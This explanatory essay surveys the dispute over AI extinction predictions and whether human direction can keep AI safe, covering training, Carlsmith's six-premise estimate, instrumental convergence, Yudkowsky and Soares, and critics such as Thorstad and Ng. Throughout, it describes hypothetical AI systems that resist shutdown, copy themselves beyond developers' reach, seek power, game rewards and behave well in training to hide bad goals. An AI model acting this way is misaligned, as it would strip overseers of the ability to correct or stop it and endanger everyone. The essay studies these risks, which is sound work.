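# Arguments Against AI Extinction Predictions, and Whether Human Direction Is Enough to Keep AI Safe

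## What is the dispute over AI extinction about?

The dispute over AI extinction is about a prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than today's could escape human control and kill everyone, or leave people alive but with no further say over their own future. Some of the researchers who build AI systems think this could happen within ten years. Their critics, who include other well-known researchers and the heads of large technology companies, answer that the prediction is too vague to act on, or that it treats a tool as if it had a will of its own, when everything AI does depends on the people who build and run it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised the worry long before any system was capable enough to justify it. It reached a larger audience in 2023, and a far larger one in September 2026.

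### How developers make an AI system

Part of the disagreement comes from how developers make AI systems. In ordinary software, programmers write the instructions that the computer follows. A modern AI model is a neural network, a vast web of simple calculating units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. Nobody sets these by hand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how training sets them in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make it a little less wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen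 material, reward outputs that people prefer or that a program confirms are correct, such as the answer to a sum, and penalise the others.

Training produces a very long list of numbers, and no one writes the model's behaviour line by line. Developers choose the data, rewards and tests, but they cannot fully predict or control what a model will do, according to Bengio and colleagues.

An AI agent uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running code or using websites, until it has completed a task, whereas a chatbot just answers a question. Developers build agents by adding software that gives a model a memory, a browser and access to a computer. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans, takes a step, checks the result and chooses the next step. By 2026, people were using agents to compare insurance plans, approach suppliers and negotiate contracts, according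 to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. Agents are useful because they can usually act without anyone approving each step, which is also why they are central to the dispute over AI extinction.

### Terms that the public argument runs together

Extinction means the death of every human being, for example from an engineered disease. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that covers both extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. If people lived comfortably under AI systems they could never again overrule or replace, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died from it.

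Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. For example, an agent might copy itself to servers its developers cannot find and keep working after they order it to stop. People can also lose control more slowly, by handing over important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this passive loss of control from active loss of control, in which systems work around or against the people overseeing them.

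Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misuse is harm that people cause by deliberately directing an AI system to a harmful end. For example, when a swindler has a chatbot write fraudulent letters, the chatbot does what its user wants, and the harm comes from how he uses it.

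One of these things can happen without the others. The coin-seeking agent was misaligned but harmless. Uuk and colleagues point out that a misaligned system may also stay under control if the safety measures around it are good enough. One problem can also cause another. Someone might instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe machines should be free of it, and that misuse would cause the loss of control. Even a permanent loss of control would not necessarily kill everyone. Someone who predicts extinction from misaligned AI is therefore making several claims, and a critic needs to refute only one of them.

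### How the dispute reached the public

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared in a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the main signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leaders from Meta signed.

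The statement was deliberately brief. The organisers explained in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern. Such wide agreement meant that the sentence contained no mechanism, date or probability. Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, rejected it that autumn. According to ReadWrite's *Google Brain founder*, he called human extinction through AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea" and accused large companies of spreading the fear so that regulation would crush their open-source competitors.

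The dispute resurfaced three years later, on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years working on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.) He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). The public had reason to listen because AI agents had broken into real computer systems that summer, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

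The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and wrote that his company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* cautioned, this was a personal estimate, not a measurement. According to The Journal's *Researcher quits leading AI company over fears technology could ‘kill us all’*, Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low but feared a superintelligence that would arise from recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Coxon also distinguished present from future risk, telling CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction" (quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders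 Fear It Could Kill Us*).

Others also gave warnings, but they did not all predict the same thing. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted by a columnist for TechCentral.ie. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a veteran AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term and warned that "most people could die". Newspapers described all of these warnings as predictions of extinction, although Christiano's warning was about most people, not everyone.

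The rejections were quick and just as mixed. In a Bloomberg TV interview reported in NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*, Ng said that the fear of extinction was "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry should work on "practical engineering problems". Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, told NDTV that extinction "isn't a credible risk" and asked why the debate was so fixed on one future event and relied so little on evidence. The investor Steve Eisman saw the warnings as an attempt to manufacture a crisis, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objected to the framing more than to the figures. In Ball's view, the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and it profited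 from the myth that its technology was too brilliant for outsiders to understand.

People often call the warnings publicity instead of arguing against them. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is fair evidence that he is sincere, but it is not evidence that the colleagues who stayed, or their employers, are sincere. The motives on either side cannot settle whether the danger is real, because neither sincerity nor a financial interest determines whether someone is right.

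### The two positions

Two of the critics' replies go beyond motive. One is the abstractness objection, which holds that extinction and loss-of-control scenarios lack the mechanism, evidence or precedent needed to guide action. This is more careful than calling the scenarios "science fiction", because a person can accept that the danger may exist and still think the scenarios don't help an official decide what to test, fund or forbid this year. The research gives the objection some support. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of traits that would matter for loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and graded the evidence overall as "weakly plausible". They stress that the grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Worried researchers can cite the direction, since the findings mostly point towards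 the danger, but critics can reply that the evidence is weak because it comes from artificial settings and from models no newer than mid-2025.

The other reply is the human-direction claim, that the outcome of AI depends on the people who build, deploy and guide it rather than on the technology itself. People use this claim to mean at least three different things, and most of the confusion in this part of the debate comes from switching between them.

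Saying that humans direct AI sometimes means that every AI action traces back to human choices. The Los Angeles Times reporter uses the idea this way, writing that AI programs follow goals set by humans but may make dangerous or illegal decisions in pursuing them.

Sometimes it is a claim about responsibility. Ng told a conference in New Delhi in October 2026 that if a man dents a wall with a hammer, nobody blames the hammer. "Hold the humans that are driving the AI responsible," he said (NDTV Profit, *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'*, 2026). He also had a good practical reason, because businesses have a strong incentive to blame a rogue AI.

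Sometimes the claim is that people can and will guide AI well. Ng argued this in the same speech. He said that engineers cannot control aeroplanes perfectly but have learned to control them pretty well by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and that AI is now in the middle of that process. Other optimists cite nuclear power or the Y2K computer bug as cases where people dealt with the trouble before it became a catastrophe.

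The claims about origin and responsibility can both be true while the claim about steering is false. In the coin example, researchers designed the training, decided where the coin would lie and set the reward, but the agent still went to the wrong place. If it had made the same mistake while driving a forklift, a court would rightly have held the people who trained it responsible. The columnist at TechCentral.ie applies the same reasoning to humanity as a whole. He expects disaster, and writes that if AI does kill everyone, the culprits will be the people who developed and imposed it in their rush to win a race.

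A safeguard has to make the bad outcome less likely. The claim about AI's origin cannot do that, because it would be equally true whether AI turned out well or killed everybody. Responsibility has a better case, since people who expect to answer for harm take more care. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, similarly argues that competition and liability already give AI companies enough incentive to develop their systems safely, according to Asianet Newsable. But liability deters harm by punishing someone afterwards, and no court would be left after extinction. A strong wish to avoid harm also doesn't give companies a method for avoiding it. Any protection responsibility offers comes from improving how people steer AI.

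So only the claim about steering would make human direction a sufficient safeguard. For that claim to hold, people must be able to steer systems more capable than any they have yet built. Hubinger doubts this when he writes that there is no plan. People must also choose to steer them. Coxon's complaint is mainly about this second requirement: he called for a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and does not believe that the industry is on course to stop racing. Finally, people must steer well, because a terrorist could direct an obedient machine to do harm.

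The abstractness objection and the claim about steering are also independent. Hooker holds the objection but shows little trust in those in charge. In the interview with NDTV, she asked why the heads of the leading companies do not act on their own safety concerns in their daily work. Christiano used to reject the objection and accept the claim about steering. He thought the danger concrete enough to spend years working on it, and Semafor notes that he long believed the technology would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Ng accepts both positions, and Hubinger currently accepts neither.

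Settling one question therefore doesn't settle the other. Even if the critics proved that no extinction scenario could inform a decision today, people might still steer AI badly in some way nobody had pictured. And if someone described a scenario precisely enough for a regulator to plan against it, that would answer the abstractness objection, but it would still be unclear whether the regulator would succeed. Ng holds both positions, and there is some tension between them. The aircraft engineers in his example improved by finding particular faults, so anyone who expects the same of AI ought to be able to say what the important faults would look like. Ng would presumably answer that they look like ordinary faults, such as insecure agents, and that fixing those is enough. That is right only if a catastrophe would arise from the same faults that smaller accidents reveal.

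## What is the argument that AI could escape human control?

The argument that AI could escape human control is that some systems would have a reason to resist correction. An AI agent that planned well and pursued a goal nobody intended might try to keep people from stopping it. A cracked aircraft wing doesn't hide from engineers, and nuclear contamination, as Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Practice on smaller faults would be poor preparation for such an agent, because it could behave well until people could no longer correct it.

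For AI to escape human control, a very capable system must be able to have a bad goal, that goal must give it reasons to seek power, and developers must be liable to produce such a goal by accident. Philosophers and computer scientists worked out most of this argument before today's AI models existed.

### Intelligence does not settle goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. (The name refers to lines at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a position on one doesn't fix the position on the other.) A machine clever enough to outwit humanity might therefore still want to. Bostrom imagines machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on an island,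 to calculate the digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. Someone can have plenty of that skill and still want something absurd. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to morality. Even if there are moral truths that move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might be excellent at planning and lack whatever it takes to grasp them. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make it better at losing, but would not make it realise that it ought to win.

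Bostrom claims only that these combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and he allows for exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis doesn't imply that bad goals are likely, or that all goals are equally likely, but it does mean that nobody can count on intelligence alone to bring good goals with it.

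### Why different goals call for the same means

A chess-playing machine can't play chess after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't value its own survival. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro generalized from cases like this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which lists tendencies he expects in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". He later used chess to explain several of them in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Self-Aware Systems, 2016). The machine should try to get more resources if they would help it play better, resist changes to its goal that would mean less chess, and copy itself if the copies could play more chess.

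Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for this pattern, in which agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek the same means. The five means he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and getting more resources. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People fill in their tax returns because failing to would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, not because they have a drive to do it. A machine could resist shutdown for the same kind of reason, without any fear of death.

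Bostrom argues that even a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources. After it made them, there would still be a tiny chance that it had miscounted or that one was faulty. It could reduce that chance by checking again, and reduce it further by using more computers to check. If acquiring extra resources has no downside for the machine, stopping is never better than acquiring more. People might interfere with the checking, and they are made of matter the machine could use, so it could have a reason to remove them even without any ill will.

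Bostrom's argument depends heavily on the condition that an agent can acquire resources without effort or sacrifice. He accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks readily available technology or has rivals of similar strength. His reasoning is strongest for a single system with no equals.

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. He imagines an AI system that runs the electricity grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its goal, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and harmful, but it doesn't threaten humanity. The system would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its planning, or stopped the operators from removing it. Carlsmith thinks training might reliably produce systems that never consider such plans, but he calls this "a delicate dance",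 because the system would have to understand that power would help it and consistently ignore this.

### Why training may not produce the intended goal

Developers shape a model through rewards and penalties rather than writing a goal into it directly. Carlsmith describes two ways this can leave a system with a goal its developers never wanted.

The reward may measure the wrong thing. In one case he cites, developers rewarded an agent in a boat race for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles hitting the same blocks. That failure was easy to notice, but such failures are harder to notice when the reward is human approval and the work is too complicated for the people judging it, because a system can then earn approval for work that only looks good. The gap between the reward and the intended goal tends to widen as systems improve. People want advanced AI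 partly because it finds solutions they wouldn't have thought of, and some of those solutions will be ways to score well without doing the job.

A system could learn the wrong goal even if its training score perfectly measured what developers wanted. Suppose developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and every exit in the training mazes happens to have a green arrow beside it. "Find the exit" and "find the green arrow" earn the same score, so the score doesn't favour the intended goal. The difference appears only in a maze where the arrow is elsewhere. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them desires for sex, status and safety. Those desires used to go along with having children, but people now satisfy them while using contraception.

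The wrong goal may even have an advantage, because it can be simpler to learn or bring quicker feedback. One precondition of the danger, according to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), is that some systems will know what they are and be able to tell training from real use. Such a system could pursue almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, because behaving well would get it released with that goal intact. Its good record would then be weak evidence that it shared its developers' aims.

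Carlsmith doesn't claim that this will happen. The systems that score best might be those that pursue what the developers reward. Developers might also search for situations that expose a bad goal, or learn to read goals from a network's internal workings. He says that how often the problem arises is an open empirical question, and researchers have since begun to study it in experiments on trained models.

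### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to turn this general worry into an argument that people could dispute step by step. The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to show what they would gain from power over people.

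The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith gave each one a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
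| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

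Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he said his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

He was most doubtful about two of the steps. He put the chance that safe systems are much harder to build at only 40%. He expected it to be very difficult to make a system that would never seek power, but developers only need one that doesn't do so in the circumstances it actually meets, and they can limit its abilities and monitor it. Selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. Companies would also have reasons not to release a system they didn't trust, including lawsuits, regulation and fear for their own safety.

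He also gave a 40% probability to the step from serious damage to the loss of all human power. By his estimate, a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a world that had suffered that much damage might well organize an effective response. He also expected warning shots, smaller failures that alert people in time, which is one reason he gave the trillion-dollar premise only 65%. But he was pessimistic about international coordination and thought less careful developers would put pressure on the others.

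The first two premises reduce the total by almost half. If someone considers them settled, the other four multiply to about 10%. The argument is more useful for finding where people disagree than for measuring the risk, and Carlsmith didn't want anyone to rely heavily on these figures. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

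### Many conditions or many routes?

Multiplying probabilities can make a fairly likely chain of premises look unlikely. For example, six premises at 80% each give 26%. Sceptics can reasonably say that a prediction with so many conditions deserves suspicion, and Carlsmith partly agreed. The whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

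Carlsmith's more worried readers thought that the six-premise format had pushed his estimate down. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one of them pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". Known biases could make the estimate too low. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total, and they find it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises have already come true. Carlsmith replied that it is also risky not to split a claim into premises, because this can hide how many things must be true. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he conceded that he was by then used to thinking in six.

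Another objection, from *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, is that Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when he could have asked what must go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The review mentions a similar concern from Nate Soares, a prominent AI safety researcher, that it might be more natural to think of catastrophe as something that could happen in many separate ways. On this view, many things have to go right for AI to be safe. Someone has to find a reliable way to train safe goals, every leading developer has to use it, and they have to keep using it as systems improve. A failure at any of these steps could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

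Counting the routes to disaster doesn't settle how likely it is, any more than counting premises does. Three routes with a 20% chance each would give a total risk of 49% if they were independent, but they are not. If safe goals turn out to be easy to train, most of the routes are ruled out together, and if safe goals turn out to be nearly impossible to train, most remain possible. Both sides are describing the same event, and they disagree about what would happen by default if developers carried on roughly as they are.

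### The case for near certainty

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because developers grow an AI system through training rather than design it, its goals will be related to what they rewarded only in tangled and unpredictable ways. Like Carlsmith, they draw on evolution, and they add that nobody who knew only what evolution selected for could have predicted that people would invent zero-calorie sweeteners. They think a superintelligence would probably have goals at least as odd, and that a world full of healthy, free people would be the best way to achieve very few of them. People would also be in the way, since they use resources and might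 build a rival, and the superintelligence would win a conflict with them because it would be more intelligent.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers won't fix this in time because they can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humans. The methods then have to work on the first system strong enough to do so, because if they fail, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can't retrieve for repair. They call for an international ban on building superintelligence.

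The word "if" in the title replaces Carlsmith's first two premises, because the book's claim is about what happens once someone has built the machine. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Carlsmith mainly about the steps he was less sure of. They are nearly certain both that present methods won't produce safe goals and that a superintelligence with unsafe goals would take everything. They also assume a more capable machine than Carlsmith does, since his systems need only beat the best humans at some important tasks. This accounts for part of the gap between their confidence and his.

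The book makes a good case that training gives developers only loose control over goals, but that isn't enough to justify near certainty. Training would have to leave AI with almost no concern for people every time, despite deliberate efforts to prevent it. Evolution involved no such efforts. In a related comparison, Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people can control much of the process that produces AI, though he adds that this control may still be inadequate. The point about rehearsal is harder to answer. Its force depends on whether a system would reveal its bad goals while it was still weak, as Carlsmith assumed when he expected warning shots.

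### Thorstad's objection to the step from goals to power

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges a step that the arguments of Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares all depend on. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that are often given the same name. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means, such as resources, would increase the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

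Thorstad doesn't dispute Goal Realization, and he isn't worried about agents pursuing power in modest ways, as people do when they work for a salary. But he argues that only Catastrophic Goal Pursuit could support a prediction of disaster, and that it doesn't follow from the other claims. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Agents usually have several goals, and they don't sacrifice all the rest for something that would help with one.

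Thorstad argues that misalignment alone would not make a system a threat to humanity. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned. To threaten humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that it outweighed everything else. Thorstad grants that training can produce wrong goals. One agent trained to open chests with keys went on to hoard keys and ignore the chests. But this was a very simple system, and he thinks that models trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge are much less likely to go wrong so crudely. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible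 moral reasons.

Some researchers have tried to prove the link to power mathematically. Thorstad examines a well-known attempt by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021. In their model an agent moves between states, each with its own reward, and the power of a state *s* is

(1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*. R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because power is about the future. The number γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is an average over all the reward functions the agent might have. In this sense, an agent has power when it is in a good position to do well whatever its goal is.

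Turner and colleagues then count how many possible goals favour each option. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in state A or state B, and the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order. Of the six possible orders, shutting down is best in two and staying on is better in four. The theorem generalises this result. If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour it as favour the other. Shutdown leaves nothing open, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

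Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He thinks it good to help an old lady across the road and terrible to rob her. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he avoids robbery only by luck. He also shows that the counting is easy to manipulate. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep in different ways. Dreamland now has the most options, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there and stay. Either this gives developers an easy fix, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is just shutdown under another name, in which case counting states is not a good way to predict what agents do. Even an agent that did avoid shutdown might be a long way from disempowering humanity.

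These objections succeed against the theorem as a prediction about real systems, but the informal argument holds up better, and Carlsmith's older report already contains most of a reply to Thorstad. Carlsmith writes that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Human restraint depends partly on how hard power is to get, and a highly capable system might get it easily. It also depends on scruples. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about the people he would harm, and whether an AI system would care about them is in dispute. An AI system with several goals would be no safer if it gave people little weight in all of them.

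GPT-4o's answers don't settle this either. Carlsmith distinguishes between understanding what people want and pursuing it. Clever agents trained with bananas as rewards might learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and behave that way to get the bananas. Such a model would also say that it would never give anyone tumours. Thorstad's evidence shows that language models aren't the literal-minded genies of older thought experiments, which rules out one route to disaster. To rule out the others, he would need evidence of what models do when good behaviour is no longer rewarded.

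Carlsmith also needs less than Thorstad asks for. His premises require that some deployed systems seek power and that their efforts add up to a catastrophe, but not that a wide range of intelligent agents be bent on domination. Thorstad could fairly respond that unless the tendency is widespread, there is little reason to expect it in the systems people build. But Carlsmith never claimed to have established the tendency. He named instrumental convergence as one of the places where his abstractions were most likely to mislead, and he gave the crucial premises probabilities well short of certainty. Thorstad's paper is therefore a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who need the tendency to hold almost without exception, but someone who puts the risk at 5% or 10% can accept much of the paper.

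### Which kinds of system the argument covers

The argument is much weaker for AI systems that don't plan for the long term. The AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter make this case for imitation learners, which are trained to copy what people do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they write that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and better training should make that outcome less likely. They also rebut six opposing arguments, most of which involve some part of the system taking over the rest for its own ends.

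Cohen and Hutter do see danger in some AI systems. They contrast imitators with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Developers train these agents to be as competent as possible, however unlike humans they become. In earlier work, Cohen and colleagues identified conditions they consider plausible under which running a sufficiently competent long-term planner would make human extinction likely. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict such planners and leave imitators largely alone.

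A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a summary of the paper appeared, agreed with the conclusion but saw a gap in the reasoning. Humans may have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, rather than because they didn't want to. Nobody knows what a faithful copy of a person would do with powers that no person has had. Another participant replied that people with $10 million rarely take great risks to reach $10 trillion. The commenter was unconvinced, and would have been surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted to get such a fortune without other people's consent if they could. This objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. Hardly anyone wants everybody dead, but many people in history would have liked to rule forever, and a machine that copied them well could cause an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

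Today's AI agents combine the two kinds, because pre-training on human text is a form of imitation and post-training rewards results. The more a system's abilities come from rewards for completing long tasks, the less Cohen and Hutter's reassurance applies to it, and the same is true of some of Thorstad's. GPT-4o may have answered him so decently largely because it had learned from human writing. If so, its answers are weak evidence about a later system trained mainly by rewarding success.

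## Are extinction scenarios too abstract to deserve attention?

Nobody has built the kind of system that Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares describe, so nobody can inspect one. Many critics object to the scenarios as too abstract for that reason, without disputing any particular premise. Their objection combines four complaints: the scenarios have no stated mechanism, no observation could refute them, nothing like them has ever happened, and they have no date. One of these complaints can apply to a warning even if the others don't.

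### Is there a mechanism?

An essay in Persuasion, an online magazine, questions the mechanism behind extinction scenarios in reply to a call for a treaty banning superintelligence. The author, who has worked with computers almost since the industry began, finds it preposterous that AI systems would "grow their own goals" and decide to exterminate humanity as a nuisance. The essay suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the doomsday argument to see how much more plausible it sounds. An AI system that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine against it.

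Answering this complaint requires a causal chain from the way developers train AI today to the death or disempowerment of everyone. Carlsmith has already supplied the part that leads to loss of control, arguing that goals don't appear spontaneously but that training can produce the wrong ones. Someone may think this unlikely, but it is a mechanism. The essay's test doesn't affect it, because AI's ability to make vaccines is a reason to want AI but doesn't show whether developers can give it safe goals.

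Extinction scenarios are much sketchier about how loss of control would lead to a world without people. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, concentrates on this step. It was written by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, one of the four a vice president at Google. The essay accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence exists, but argues that it would depend on people for electricity, chips, raw materials and repairs. It would therefore have a reason to keep them alive, just as people have a reason to preserve the plants that produce oxygen. That would change only if machines could do all the mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making themselves. The essay calls each major step towards such an economy a checkpoint, where people could notice the danger and intervene. Giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction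 would be another checkpoint.

A superintelligence might instead persuade people to build whatever it needed. Richards and colleagues reply that society should fight manipulation by AI as it already fights phishing, with training and software. They add that regulators can't act on guesses about a superintelligence's tactics. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues think that anyone relying on the checkpoints underestimates such a system. By definition it would plan and persuade far better than people, so it might make money on the financial markets or sway public opinion with convincing fakes.

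That is a good reason not to rely on the checkpoints, but it barely explains how a system would get past them. The argument rests mostly on the definition of superintelligence, and saying that a far cleverer system would find a way doesn't identify one. The system's dependence on people isn't much comfort either, because it could need human workers and still never let them overrule it. The objection that the mechanism is missing is therefore weak against predictions of loss of control and much stronger against predictions of extinction. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, later tried to fill that gap by examining particular ways AI might kill everyone.

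### GPT-2 and the problem of false alarms

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. Her example is the use of AI models to operate nuclear systems. Sara Hooker also asks for evidence, and points to a past alarm. In her 2026 interview with NDTV, she recalled that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had thought the language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Many models have come out since, and GPT-2 now "seems like a quaint memory". Hooker still wants people to discuss safety, but in precise terms.

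The false alarm over GPT-2 is a reason to trust the people who raised it a little less next time. It is much weaker evidence that advanced AI is safe. In 2019 OpenAI worried mainly that people would misuse GPT-2, for example to mass-produce fake news, and Hooker herself says that the focus on extinction is new. The argument for loss of control also implies that weak models don't pose this risk, because they can't plan well enough to resist anyone.

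GPT-2's harmlessness is only weak evidence against the argument. Suppose someone gives the argument a 10% chance of being right, and thinks a model as weak as GPT-2 had a 99% chance of proving harmless if the argument is right and a 100% chance if it is wrong. When GPT-2 proves harmless, they should lower their estimate only to 9.9%.

But people who warn of extinction could also say that every later harmless model was too weak, until one killed everybody, and then no harmless model would ever count against them. Their warning becomes refutable if they say in advance which abilities make a model dangerous and what they expect to see once a model has them. Suppose they had predicted that a model able to do a month's work unaided would have a 50% chance of resisting correction. If such a model never resisted, the same 10% would fall to about 5%.

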